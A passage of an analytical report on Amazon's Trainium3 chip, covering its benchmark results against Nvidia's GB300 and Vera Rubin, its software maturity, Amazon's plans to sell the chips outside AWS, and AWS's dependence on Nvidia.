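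These costs look tiny because they count input tokens too, including cached ones. In SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.3*, a ranking from 4 December, each GPU in a GB300 system processes 52,305 tokens per second, or 188 million per hour, when each user gets 125 tokens per second. At $2.31 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost 1.2 cents. If every request had the median input and output lengths, only about 163 of the 52,305 tokens would be output, and a whole request would cost less than a fifth of a cent.

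SemiAnalysis has published the test's code and data, so chipmakers can check the results for mistakes. It also sells research on the accelerator market, and its articles are often very enthusiastic. But it doesn't simply favor Nvidia's competitors; in August, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia well ahead of AMD on several models.

### Twice the output per dollar of a GB300

Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to AgentX on 25 November, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). Two days later, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reported that Trainium3 had better performance relative to total cost of ownership than every other accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin, at every speed on the curve.

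The test used GLM-5.2/5.3 in FP4. Faisal gives the results at four speeds. The last column converts them to output per chip, using SemiAnalysis's assumed costs of $1.05 per hour for a Trainium3 and $2.31 per hour for each GPU in a GB300 system.

| Speed per user | Output per dollar, compared with GB300 | Output per chip, compared with GB300 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 tokens/s | 1.98 times | 0.90 times |
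| About 190 tokens/s | 2.18 times | 0.99 times |
| About 250 tokens/s | 2.28 times | 1.04 times |
| About 350 tokens/s | 2.01 times | 0.91 times |

A Trainium3 thus produces about as much as a GB300 GPU at less than half the cost. The 4% in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) probably refers to output per chip, since it matches Trainium3's lead at the best of the four speeds.

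The cost figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a very large cloud company would pay to own and run the chips. Even at 140 tokens per second, where Trainium3's lead is smallest, the chip would be better value than the GB300 at any cost below $2.08 per hour, which is almost twice the estimate.

AWS's customers, however, pay what AWS charges to rent the chips. If it charged the same for both, customers would get about the same output per dollar from either one. If it charged 60% as much for Trainium3, they would get 50% to 73% more output per dollar from it. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to AWS's own costs than to its customers' savings.

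Chen and colleagues say the advantage doesn't come only from Amazon's cheap supply chain. Trainium3's output per chip supports this, because it keeps up with a GPU that has far more computing power and bandwidth. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis credits wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many chips. Each chip then holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from many users, so each time it fetches an expert's weights, it uses them to process more tokens.

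The GB300 may also have been running well below its potential. EconoTimes and Faisal both say the test ran on vLLM, the open-source software that also supports Ergo. In the December ranking, the GB300 reached its 52,305 tokens per second with different software, SGLang combined with Nvidia's Dynamo. The ranking doesn't include Trainium3, which would need about 23,800 tokens per second per chip to match that cost. If the GB300 is about twice as fast with SGLang and Dynamo as it was in the Trainium3 comparison, Trainium3's lead at that speed disappears.

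Software can make that much difference. Quilici and colleagues describe one change to SGLang that raised output by 141% in AgentX with a different model, although the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. In the December ranking, the GB200 also costs 2.1 cents per million tokens, about half its cost in the earlier table, at nearly the same speed. The chip is the same, so the most likely reason is newer or different software.

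SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* makes the general point that a gap between chips in a chart partly reflects how much work engineers have put into each one. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that when Google's TPU, another competing AI chip, did well in the benchmark, Nvidia responded with new results of its own. Nvidia may well do the same after Trainium3's debut. Faisal writes that SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 figures an "official preview" that could still change.

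The result also covers only one model. Trainium3 may not be twice as good as the GB300 on others, because the ranking of the chips can change with the model. In August, AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 on part of the curve for Kimi K3, but on Qwen3.5 Nvidia was more than 20 times better than AMD at 90 tokens per second.

The tested system also probably wasn't the 144-chip UltraServer. Chen and colleagues call it "Trainium 3 PDS", and Patel and colleagues use a similar code name for the smaller, air-cooled version with 64 chips. The larger version could spread the experts over more chips, but it needs liquid cooling, so its cost per chip may differ.

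### Vera Rubin and the wait for the first token

Sources disagree on whether the comparison included Vera Rubin. Chen and colleagues say it is the only system that beats Trainium3, but Faisal says it wasn't in the test. They may disagree because Nvidia produced the Vera Rubin results itself. Faisal says Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, according to Nvidia's numbers on the same dashboard.

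SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a Vera Rubin GPU at $3.61 per hour, about 3.4 times that of a Trainium3. To deliver 3.3 times as much output per dollar, each GPU must produce about 11 times as much as a Trainium3. That is plausible because Rubin has 4.5 times the memory bandwidth and about 20 times the FP4 compute for inference, and AgentX involves both prefill and decode.

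Nvidia has published even larger multiples. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claimed token costs up to 35 times lower than on the GB300. Those results used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. The GLM figures imply an advantage of only about 7 times over the GB300, if they apply at similar speeds. Multiples like Nvidia's can be very large near the older system's top speed, where it can serve only a few users at once and its cost per token rises sharply.

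Trainium3's lead is over a generation of chips that Nvidia is already replacing. AWS now rents out Vera Rubin, so even a sevenfold advantage would matter to Amazon.

Trainium3 is also slower to start answering. EconoTimes reports a 90th-percentile time to first token of 4.5 seconds for Trainium3 and 1.8 seconds for the GB300, meaning that one request in ten takes longer than that. Quilici and colleagues consider 0.2 to 5 seconds normal for agents in production, so Trainium3 is near the top of that range.

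The wait matters because agents' answers are usually short. At 250 tokens per second, a median answer of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to generate. Adding the wait for the first token gives:

| | Wait for first token | Generating 444 tokens | Total | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 4.5 s | 1.8 s | 6.3 s | 71 tokens/s |
| GB300 | 1.8 s | 1.8 s | 3.6 s | 124 tokens/s |

Trainium3 takes 75% longer than the GB300 on these slow-starting requests, even though both generate text at the same speed. Most requests start sooner, and Chen and colleagues describe Trainium3 as very competitive in total response time. But if an agent makes 100 requests in a row, about ten will wait at least this long.

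The likely cause is Trainium3's limited arithmetic, which slows prefill. The cache avoids most of that work in a continuing session, but a new helper agent starts without a cache. Trainium3SR still uses Trainium3 chips for prefill, so it would not remove this weakness, though it could shorten the wait somewhat by freeing those chips from decode.

### Full memory speed with small transfers

SemiAnalysis also tested individual parts of the chip with a separate set of programs, UBenchX. Before each measurement, it calculated the performance the hardware should be able to reach, which makes errors easier to notice. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can reach its peak memory bandwidth with small transfers, which they say is impossible on Nvidia's GPUs.

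Each transfer needs a descriptor, a short instruction that specifies where the data is, how much to move and where to put it. The time it takes to prepare a descriptor hardly matters for large transfers, but with small ones the memory can sit idle until the next one is ready. Trainium3 has dedicated hardware for preparing descriptors, called Descriptor Generation Engines.

Language models often need small transfers. In the earlier example with 60 layers, each layer stores 2,048 bytes per token in the KV cache. Suppose the software keeps the cache in blocks of 64 tokens and splits each block evenly across eight chips. Each chip then holds 16 kilobytes of a block per layer, and a session's blocks may be scattered across the chip's memory. Reading pieces of that size at 4.9 terabytes per second takes about 300 million transfers per second.

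If each transfer left the memory idle for just 5 nanoseconds, the chip would lose most of its speed. (The 5 nanoseconds are an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement.)

| Size of each transfer | Time to move the data at 4.9 TB/s | Time including the delay | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 KB | 3.3 ns | 8.3 ns | 40% |
| 128 KB | 27 ns | 32 ns | 84% |
| 1 MB | 214 ns | 219 ns | 98% |

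Software can avoid some of this by combining small pieces into larger ones, but that takes work and isn't always possible. A chip that handles small pieces well is also easier to program, because engineers don't have to arrange the data so carefully.

The finding could help explain why Trainium3 keeps up with the GB300. If decode speed depended only on memory bandwidth, a Trainium3 using all of its bandwidth would match a GB300 using 61% of its own. But the microbenchmark doesn't show how much of the AgentX result comes from small transfers.

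Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara, Trainium's chief architect Ron Diamant and several colleagues taught the testers how the chip works and helped validate the experiments. Their help makes mistakes in the Trainium3 measurements less likely, but it could also have steered the testers toward what the chip does best. Because the code is open, Nvidia's engineers can try to show that a GPU does reach full bandwidth with small transfers.

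### Training software and the comparison with CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, has long been the company's strongest defense against competing chips. Patel and colleagues attribute CUDA's strength more to the millions of outside developers who have built on it than to Nvidia's own engineers. Many research projects include CUDA-specific code, which doesn't run on Trainium.

This is less of a problem for inference than for training. An operator who serves one model to thousands of users can justify the work of optimizing it for a new chip, and software such as vLLM already does much of that work. Researchers who train models keep trying new designs, and each design may need an operation that the chip's software doesn't yet support.

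Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. Until recently, using it on Trainium required PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that collected a model's operations and compiled them together before running them. Researchers had to add special commands to their programs and could not use PyTorch's normal tools for splitting work among many chips. Errors were also harder to find, because the chip did not run each line as the program reached it.

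AWS has since replaced the add-on with TorchNeuron, which lets PyTorch work directly with Trainium. In eager mode, the chip executes each operation immediately, so a researcher can inspect the result before continuing. PyTorch's standard compiler and tools for distributed training work too. Ideally, a researcher only has to replace "cuda" with "neuron" where the program selects the chip. AWS goes further in its advertising and says existing PyTorch code runs without changes.

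Chen and Patel (2026) tried the new software on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks in October, as they describe in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. They called the experience great and preferred Trainium's profiler to Nvidia's and AMD's. A profiler shows what each part of the chip is doing and when. But they ran into a couple of bugs and concluded that Trainium's software is "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

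Two weeks of use by experts is also not enough to tell how well the software works for ordinary customers' varied work. A research team that switches would probably run its standard models without much trouble but lose time on the unusual parts of its work. For a small team, a few weeks of engineers' time could easily cost more than the team saves on chips.

The software is improving quickly. Chen and Patel report that AWS runs automated tests on up to 80,000 processor cores, which should catch many bugs before customers do, and that it has hired the engineer who led Google's work on PyTorch for TPUs. As of December 2025, AWS planned to let programmers treat Trainium3's eight cores as one, which most researchers prefer, but not until mid-2026.

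### What customers and other benchmarks add

Anthropic is the most important example of a customer using Trainium at scale. Chen and Patel write that it runs Claude in production on Trainium2 and Trainium3 and also uses the chips to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. At AWS's conference in December 2025, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic presented programs that kept Trainium3's main arithmetic unit busy 90% of the time. That figure comes from Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor, and covers selected operations rather than a complete model.

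Anthropic's success is also hard for most customers to copy. Patel and colleagues say Anthropic uses its own inference software and writes all its own kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the chip. A company that can do this depends much less on the quality of AWS's software or on CUDA.

AWS says that on Bedrock, Trainium3 produces more than five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, with similar response times. This compares Trainium3 only with its predecessor, so it doesn't help a customer choose between Trainium and Nvidia.

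Other benchmarks could provide a check on SemiAnalysis's results. MLPerf, an established set of industry tests, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a given accuracy. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's platform had results in every training test in the November 2026 round, so Trainium lacked results in at least one. NVIDIA (2026) also reported results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that, like AgentX, covers inference for agents. If AWS submitted Trainium3 to both, buyers could compare its training speed with Nvidia's and see whether it keeps its advantage in inference in a test that SemiAnalysis did not design.

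## Whether Amazon sells its chips or only rents them

Amazon was not yet selling AI chips when SemiAnalysis published *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* on 4 December 2026. Despite the headline's present tense, Xie and colleagues write that outside sales of Trainium3 will begin in 2027.

### Four ways to supply a chip

Amazon can use a chip for its own business, rent it out from an AWS data center, install and run it in a customer's building, or sell it outright.

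| | Who owns the chip | Who maintains it | What the customer pays for | Trainium in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Amazon | Amazon | Nothing | Yes |
| Rental | Amazon | AWS | Time on the chip, or tokens | Yes |
| AWS machines in the customer's building | Amazon | AWS | Use of the machines, usually for years | Yes |
| Outright sale | Customer | Customer or a contractor | The hardware | Planned for late 2027 |

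Most outside customers rent Amazon's chips. They can rent a whole Trainium3 server and run their own software on it, or pay per token to use a model on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer may not know which chip runs the model.

In 2019 AWS also began putting its own machines in customers' buildings with Outposts, racks of servers for companies that need to keep their data on site. In December 2025 it added AI Factories, which can contain both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. The customer provides the building and the electricity, and AWS runs the machines. The customer is still paying for a service rather than buying the chips, even though the chips are outside Amazon's data centers.

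A customer who buys chips can keep them for as long as they work, resell them or use them alongside another company's cloud. The buyer also takes over the risk, now carried by Amazon, that better chips will come out before the old ones have paid for themselves.

Jassy's written statement of the plan could mean either that Amazon will sell the chips or that AWS will run the machines that contain them. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) quotes him saying that customers want Trainium "available outside of AWS". He was clearer on the October earnings call, where he predicted a "very significant business selling chips externally", according to *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026).

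Annapurna has sold chips before, though not AI chips. In 2016, a year after Amazon bought it, the group announced a line of processors for home routers and storage devices, which it sold to manufacturers such as Asus and Synology. But a cheap router chip needs far less support than a rack of accelerators.

### From the reorganization to a date

Xie and colleagues trace the sales plan to the reorganization that moved Annapurna out of AWS in December 2025. DeSantis, who now oversees the group, reports to Jassy, not to Garman. They write that Annapurna also has a separate profit-and-loss account.

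This changes the group's incentives. Inside AWS, its main purpose was to make AWS cheaper and better, and selling chips to others would have left fewer for AWS. A group with its own profit target can treat AWS as its largest customer and look for others. Outsiders can't check how well this works, because Amazon still reports quarterly results for only three segments: North America, International and AWS.

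Amazon's statements became more definite over the following year:

| 2026 | What Amazon's executives said |
|---|---|
| April | Jassy writes to shareholders that it is "quite possible" Amazon will sell racks of its chips |
| June | DeSantis says Amazon is looking for ways to reach more customers; an AWS executive reportedly confirms early talks with buyers |
| July | Jassy sees a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside AWS |
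| October | Jassy says sales will start in late 2027 |

*Amazon Is Considering Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Bloomberg, 2026) covers the April letter, and *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (Curry, 2026) covers DeSantis's remarks at a conference in Paris. The April letter came more than three months before the July statement, although *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) describes the July statement as the first sign of outside sales.

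Amazon was preparing to sell Trainium by the end of November. Annapurna's engineers are testing the chips in data centers that AWS didn't build and with different types of networking equipment, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). DeSantis has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to develop a sales strategy. Amazon plans to sell complete systems at first, rather than individual chips that buyers would have to build into servers.

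On 7 December, EconoTimes reported that Amazon had not disclosed a price, a customer, an exact date or the systems' specifications. Ehsan adds that there is no target for sales volume or revenue, and that Jassy wants to review the balance between selling and renting "probably every year". Amazon could therefore keep its promise by selling a few racks to one company.

It isn't certain which chip Amazon will sell. Xie and colleagues say Trainium3, but Ehsan writes that Amazon didn't name a generation, and TechSpot expects Trainium4 to compete for outside buyers too. By late 2027 Trainium3 will be two years old, while the first Trainium4 systems will have only just gone into production. Amazon says customers had reserved a significant part of Trainium4's supply by April, so AWS may want to keep the first systems for itself.

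### What Amazon counts as chip revenue

Amazon reports billions of dollars in revenue from its chips, but that revenue does not necessarily come from selling them. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon put the run rate of its chips business above $25 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so this is equivalent to more than $6.25 billion a quarter. The previous quarter's run rate was above $20 billion, a figure that Amazon (2026) defined as covering Graviton, Trainium and Nitro.

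鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports that AWS's run rate rose 8.9% to $184 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $169 billion in the second. Amazon earns its $25 billion in chip revenue by renting the chips out through AWS, so that money is already included in AWS's revenue and made up roughly 15% of it in the second quarter.

Amazon doesn't explain in its results how much of a rental payment it counts as chip revenue. A customer who rents a Graviton5 server also pays for memory, electricity, the building and the staff who maintain it. Amazon might count the whole payment or only a share of it.

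Amazon can't be crediting its chips business with the full price of every server that contains one of its chips. Modern EC2 servers, including those with Intel processors or Nvidia GPUs, contain Amazon's Nitro cards, so the total would include most of EC2 and probably far exceed 15% of AWS. For Nitro, at least, Amazon must count a smaller share of the server's price or use an internal price.

The same quarterly results give a run rate above $25 billion for AWS's AI business. The two figures are similar by coincidence, and we can't add them because revenue from renting out Trainium presumably counts toward both. Revenue from ordinary web servers running on Graviton counts only toward the chips total, while revenue from renting out Nvidia GPUs counts mostly toward the AI total.

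In April, Jassy also said that the chips business would have revenue of about $50 billion a year if it stood alone and sold its products the way Nvidia does. The Next Web's *Amazon’s chip business could be worth $50 billion, Jassy says* (2026) applies this figure to all three chip families, whereas HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját AI-chipeket kezd árulni az Amazon* (2026) attributes it to Trainium alone. TechSpot explains that the figure includes hypothetical sales to AWS itself. It is therefore not a forecast of what outside buyers will spend.

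It may seem odd that selling the chips would bring in more than twice as much as renting them. Jassy also says that a rented chip earns more than a sold one over its life of five to six years. Both can be true when a business is growing quickly, because a sale brings in all the money at once and rent arrives over years. Suppose a chip sells for $25,000 or rents for $14,000 a year over five years, and a company installs its chips evenly through each year:

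| Revenue | Year 1: 100,000 new chips | Year 2: 200,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| If it sells them | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| If it rents them out | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

In the second year, selling brings in almost twice as much as renting. But each rented chip eventually earns $70,000. If the company stopped making chips after the second year, it would have no sales revenue in the third, while 300,000 rented chips would earn $4.2 billion that year.

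Nvidia's data center revenue reached $89 billion in one quarter, or $356 billion at an annual rate. That is 14 times Amazon's reported chip revenue and about 7 times the hypothetical $50 billion. The second ratio is fairer because both of its figures are for hardware sales.

As of April, customers had also committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). These commitments are nine times the $25 billion run rate, but they cover several years and only one of the three chip families. Amazon will record the money as revenue only as customers use the chips.

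The largest known commitments come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon describes OpenAI's as an agreement to use Trainium "through AWS infrastructure", so it is a rental. 鲍 reports that commitments for Trainium and Graviton grew more than twentyfold in the year to October. These commitments are good evidence of demand for Amazon's chips, but they don't show that customers want to buy the chips rather than rent them.

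### The markup argument

Xie and colleagues think Amazon has a strong case for selling its chips because its competitors charge "huge markups". They quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "your margin is my opportunity." The argument holds only if competitors' prices are far above their costs, Amazon's costs are low, and its chips are good enough for buyers to consider. Amazon could then charge less than Nvidia and still make a profit.

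The assumption about markups is the easiest to accept. Nvidia's gross margin has been roughly 75% in recent years. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 would sell for $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for a similar GB200, according to TechSpot. If a Trainium3 cost Amazon $10,000 to make, which is only a guess, a price of $22,500 would leave a gross margin of 56%.

But high margins also give Nvidia room to cut prices. At a margin of 75%, a product that sells for $53,000 costs about $13,000 to make. Nvidia could halve the price and still have a margin of about 50%. Amazon's opportunity is largest while Nvidia can sell everything it makes at the current price, because Nvidia then has little reason to offer discounts.

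Amazon's low costs are plausible too. In *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reports that Jassy told investors that owning the chip makes it "more cost-effective for ourselves". In his April letter, Jassy expected Trainium at full scale to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to add several percentage points to AWS's operating margin compared with running inference on other companies' chips.

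These savings, however, are on chips that AWS uses itself. An outside buyer would also pay Amazon's margin, which would shrink the cost advantage in SemiAnalysis's benchmark. Amazon has some room to add a margin, since Trainium3's total cost would have to almost double before the GB300 matched its value.

The comparison with Vera Rubin is much worse for Amazon. By Nvidia's own results, Vera Rubin delivers 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, even with Nvidia's markup included. To match that, the total cost of a Trainium3, including electricity, would have to fall from $1.05 to about $0.32 per hour. Amazon probably couldn't do this even if it gave up its profit. By late 2027 the argument will therefore depend mainly on Trainium4, whose price and measured performance nobody outside Amazon knows.

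Graviton might be easier to sell because many companies already have Arm software and wouldn't need to learn a new way of programming. TechSpot reports that Graviton sales could follow the first Trainium systems.

### Running the chips outside AWS

Renting spares customers much of the difficulty of using an unusual chip. In its account of DeSantis's September talk, Amazon says customers get the benefits of its hardware "by simply launching an instance". AWS has already connected the machines, installed the drivers and replaced any broken parts. A company that buys a rack needs people who can do this work, or a contract with Amazon to do it.

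Amazon also designed the chips for its own data centers. Its largest Trainium3 servers need liquid cooling and rely on Nitro cards and AWS's EFA network to work with other servers. Many other data centers use different network equipment and management software. Amazon's tests at other sites should reveal compatibility problems, and selling complete systems reduces the number of combinations of equipment and software it has to support. The standard Nvidia racks that Amazon planned for Trainium4 could also help, because other data centers may already have space, power and cooling for them.

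The cost of support reduces the margin at the center of the SemiAnalysis argument. The cost per chip would be highest for the first customers, since Amazon would have to keep engineers and spare parts ready for a small number of machines. Supporting one buyer with tens of thousands of chips in one place would cost much less per chip than supporting a hundred buyers with one rack each.

Software is another obstacle. TechSpot reports that Reactor, a startup, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026. The move took a couple of months, with help from several Amazon employees and a large group of AI agents. Reactor was impressed by how quickly the software was improving but still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

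Besides its PyTorch software, Amazon now offers a tool that gives programmers detailed control over the order of operations and the use of memory. According to TechSpot, Amazon is also paying $7.5 billion for most of the technology and team of Decart AI, which makes tools for running software on different chips. Such tools also help customers who rent Trainium, so Amazon doesn't need to justify the whole expense by selling chips.

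### Limited supply and lost rent

DeSantis thinks the main challenge for outside sales is supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, also connects the decision to sell with TSMC's capacity. TSMC also makes advanced chips for most of Amazon's competitors, and Jassy says that "everybody gets an allocation". If Amazon has no additional chips to sell, a low price can't win it many buyers.

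Amazon would need to sell about 440,000 Trainium3 chips at $22,500 each to reach $10 billion in outside sales. Millward reports that in October AWS was installing accelerators, including Nvidia's, at a rate of about one every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year. At that rate, AWS would install 440,000 in about ten weeks. The $10 billion would be less than 5% of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

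Memory could be a second bottleneck. Millward mentions its high cost, and each Trainium3 needs 144 gigabytes of HBM. If the price of HBM rose by $10 per gigabyte, each chip would cost $1,440 more to make, which is more than 6% of a $22,500 price. Amazon would find it hard to pass that increase on to customers because it competes on price.

While chips are scarce, each one Amazon sells is one AWS can't rent out. Jassy says customers take new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it. Amazon (2026) expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it over the two years. AWS could probably use all the Trainium chips Amazon can get. Customers who rent them often pay for storage and databases as well.

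Selling chips would make more sense if Amazon had chips but lacked buildings or electricity for them, because a buyer with an empty data center could use chips that AWS would otherwise have to store. Some buyers would also never rent from AWS, for legal or strategic reasons, and Jassy estimates that 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems outside the cloud. Selling to these buyers doesn't replace an AWS rental unless the chips could have gone to another AWS customer.

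Selling chips also brings in cash sooner than renting them out. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investments, was negative $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, so Amazon has a reason to sell some chips even if renting them would eventually earn more.

### What Google's TPU sales suggest

Google is the closest precedent. It developed its TPU for its own services, began renting it to cloud customers in 2018 and later allowed a customer to buy it. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated the following month that the deal combined sales and rentals:

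| Part of the deal | Chips | Value | Value per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in finished racks | 400,000 | About $10 billion | $25,000 |
| Rented through Google Cloud | 600,000 | About $42 billion | $70,000 |

Each rented chip brings in 2.8 times as much revenue as a sold one, the same ratio as in the earlier example because the prices are the same. Google must pay for buildings, electricity and operation from the rental income, so the difference in profit is smaller. Still, these estimates suggest why a cloud company would want to keep renting out most of its chips even after it starts selling some.

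The deal shows that a company can sell a chip it designed for its own data centers. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPU and sells the racks, confirmed the $10 billion order and reported another for $11 billion. Selling TPUs doesn't appear to have held back Google's cloud business. CRN, which published Millward's article, reported in 2026 that Google Cloud's sales had grown by 103%, though they might have grown faster if Google had kept all the chips.

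But Anthropic was an unusually easy customer for Google to support. It had used TPUs for years, has engineers who program several kinds of chips, and was buying enough TPUs to make the effort worthwhile. Its purchase is little evidence of whether an ordinary company could manage with a few racks. Google also had Broadcom, an established chip supplier, to deliver the hardware, while Amazon is still working out how to sell its own chips.

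Amazon's first buyers will probably be large AI companies too, and Google already has a strong position with Anthropic, the most obvious candidate. HardverFokusz.hu puts Anthropic's commitments for Google's TPU capacity at $286 billion or more. All customers together had committed $225 billion to Trainium by April, although that total may have grown since. In December, The Information described AWS as a laggard in AI chips. Jassy says only two companies have both a large cloud and a chip good enough to sell to others, and Google, the other one, has a head start of about two years.

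## How far AWS depends on Nvidia

AWS can depend on Nvidia in several ways, and a new Amazon chip may reduce one kind of dependence without changing the others. AWS may buy a large share of its new accelerators from Nvidia. Its customers may have software that runs only on Nvidia's chips. Amazon's own systems may contain Nvidia technology, and AWS may have little power to negotiate a lower price. Even without Nvidia, AWS would need the companies that make chips and memory for both Amazon and Nvidia.

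Techstrong IT says the large cloud companies face a "difficult balancing act" because they are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia while buying enormous numbers of Nvidia chips.

### Nvidia's share of new accelerators

Garman said in his re:Invent keynote that AWS had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over the next two years, Haranas reports. The claim to the largest fleet is AWS's own, but Nvidia has confirmed the planned purchases.

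In March 2026, AWS agreed to buy a million Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2027, according to Techzine. In August it added 2 million for 2027 and 2028 because demand had exceeded its expectations. That brings the total to 3 million, as noted in 中华网's *亚马逊AWS宣布2027~2028年额外部署200万块NVIDIA GPU* (2026).

The newest Nvidia servers on AWS come in two sizes. Buck writes that the larger P7-VeraRubin UltraServers have 2.3 times the GPU compute of the GB300 version and suit models with several trillion parameters. The smaller P7-Rubin instances have 2.6 times the compute of their B300 predecessors and suit models of up to about a trillion parameters. Until Trainium4 arrives, customers who want the most powerful accelerator on AWS will have to rent one of these.

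AWS doesn't publish Nvidia's share of its accelerators, but we can estimate it from Jassy's October figure of one chip every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year. Two million Nvidia GPUs over two years is a million a year, or 44% of the total.

This assumes that AWS keeps up the October pace, that Jassy was counting every type of accelerator and that the GPUs arrive evenly. It also leaves out the March order. If half of that order arrives in 2027, Nvidia's share for the year could be much higher, unless AWS also installs accelerators faster. For the faster pace, the table uses a 40% increase, the same rate at which Amazon expects AWS's revenue to grow.

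| Assumptions for 2027 | Nvidia GPUs | All accelerators | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August order only, October pace | 1 million | 2.25 million | 44% |
| August order only, 40% faster | 1 million | 3.15 million | 32% |
| Half of the March order as well, October pace | 1.5 million | 2.25 million | 67% |
| Half of the March order as well, 40% faster | 1.5 million | 3.15 million | 48% |

From 2026 through 2028, the 3 million GPUs would again be 44% of all accelerators at the October pace. If the pace rose by 40% a year, their share would be 31%. AWS may also buy GPUs outside these plans. StorageReview lists the GPUs in the August order as Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, but AWS is also adding servers with the smaller RTX PRO 4500.

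The remaining accelerators are probably mostly Trainium. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips across three generations, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Installing another 1.25 million in a year would nearly double that number, which is consistent with Amazon's statement that its chip business is more than doubling its revenue each year.

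A share by count gives a Trainium3 the same weight as a Rubin GPU, which has 4.5 times the memory bandwidth. The next table keeps the 44% by count and weights each chip by its total cost of ownership or its specifications. The costs are the SemiAnalysis estimates from the benchmark comparison, and Trainium4's specifications are Amazon's projections.

| Nvidia's share, measured by | B300 and Trainium3 | Rubin and Trainium3 | Rubin and Trainium4 |
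|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Total cost of ownership | 64% | 73% | Unknown |
| Memory bandwidth | 57% | 78% | 42% |
| FP4 arithmetic for inference | 83% | 94% | 61% |

As long as Trainium3 is Amazon's main chip, Nvidia supplies most of AWS's new computing power by all of these measures except the number of chips. Trainium4 could change that for memory bandwidth, and therefore for decode, but few Trainium4 chips will be running before 2028.

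Nvidia's share of spending is higher still, because Amazon pays Nvidia's markup on GPUs but gets its own chips at cost. A million GPUs would cost $53 billion at $53,000 each, the estimated price of a GB200. At the earlier guess of $10,000 each, 1.25 million Trainium3 chips would cost $12.5 billion. Nvidia would receive about 81% of the total. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts Amazon's capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, which also has to pay for buildings, robots and satellites. Nvidia's $53 billion would be almost a quarter of that.

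### The work that already runs on Trainium

Bedrock is Amazon's best evidence that it needs Nvidia less. In 2025 Jassy said that Trainium already handled most of Bedrock's tokens, according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents*. Amazon repeated in December 2026 that Trainium carries most of Bedrock's traffic. In between, Bedrock's token volume grew almost 17-fold in a year, 鲍 reports. If Trainium handled more than half of the tokens before and after that growth, its own volume must have grown at least about 8.5-fold.

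A majority of tokens isn't necessarily a majority of the computing, because a small model uses much less computing per token than a large one. Bedrock is also only part of AWS's AI business, and its figures exclude customers who rent accelerators directly.

Amazon also says that almost 80% of the 100 largest American companies use Trainium through Bedrock, according to 金融界. That number shows how widely the chip is used, but a company would presumably count even if it sent Bedrock only a few requests.

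Schultz writes for Amazon that Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium capacity. The chip count has some outside support from SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers with satellite images and expected AWS's largest campus alone to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

Amazon is also the source for OpenAI's commitment to 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The commitment doesn't begin until 2027, so it is evidence of future demand and has not yet replaced any GPUs.

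### Customers who need Nvidia's software

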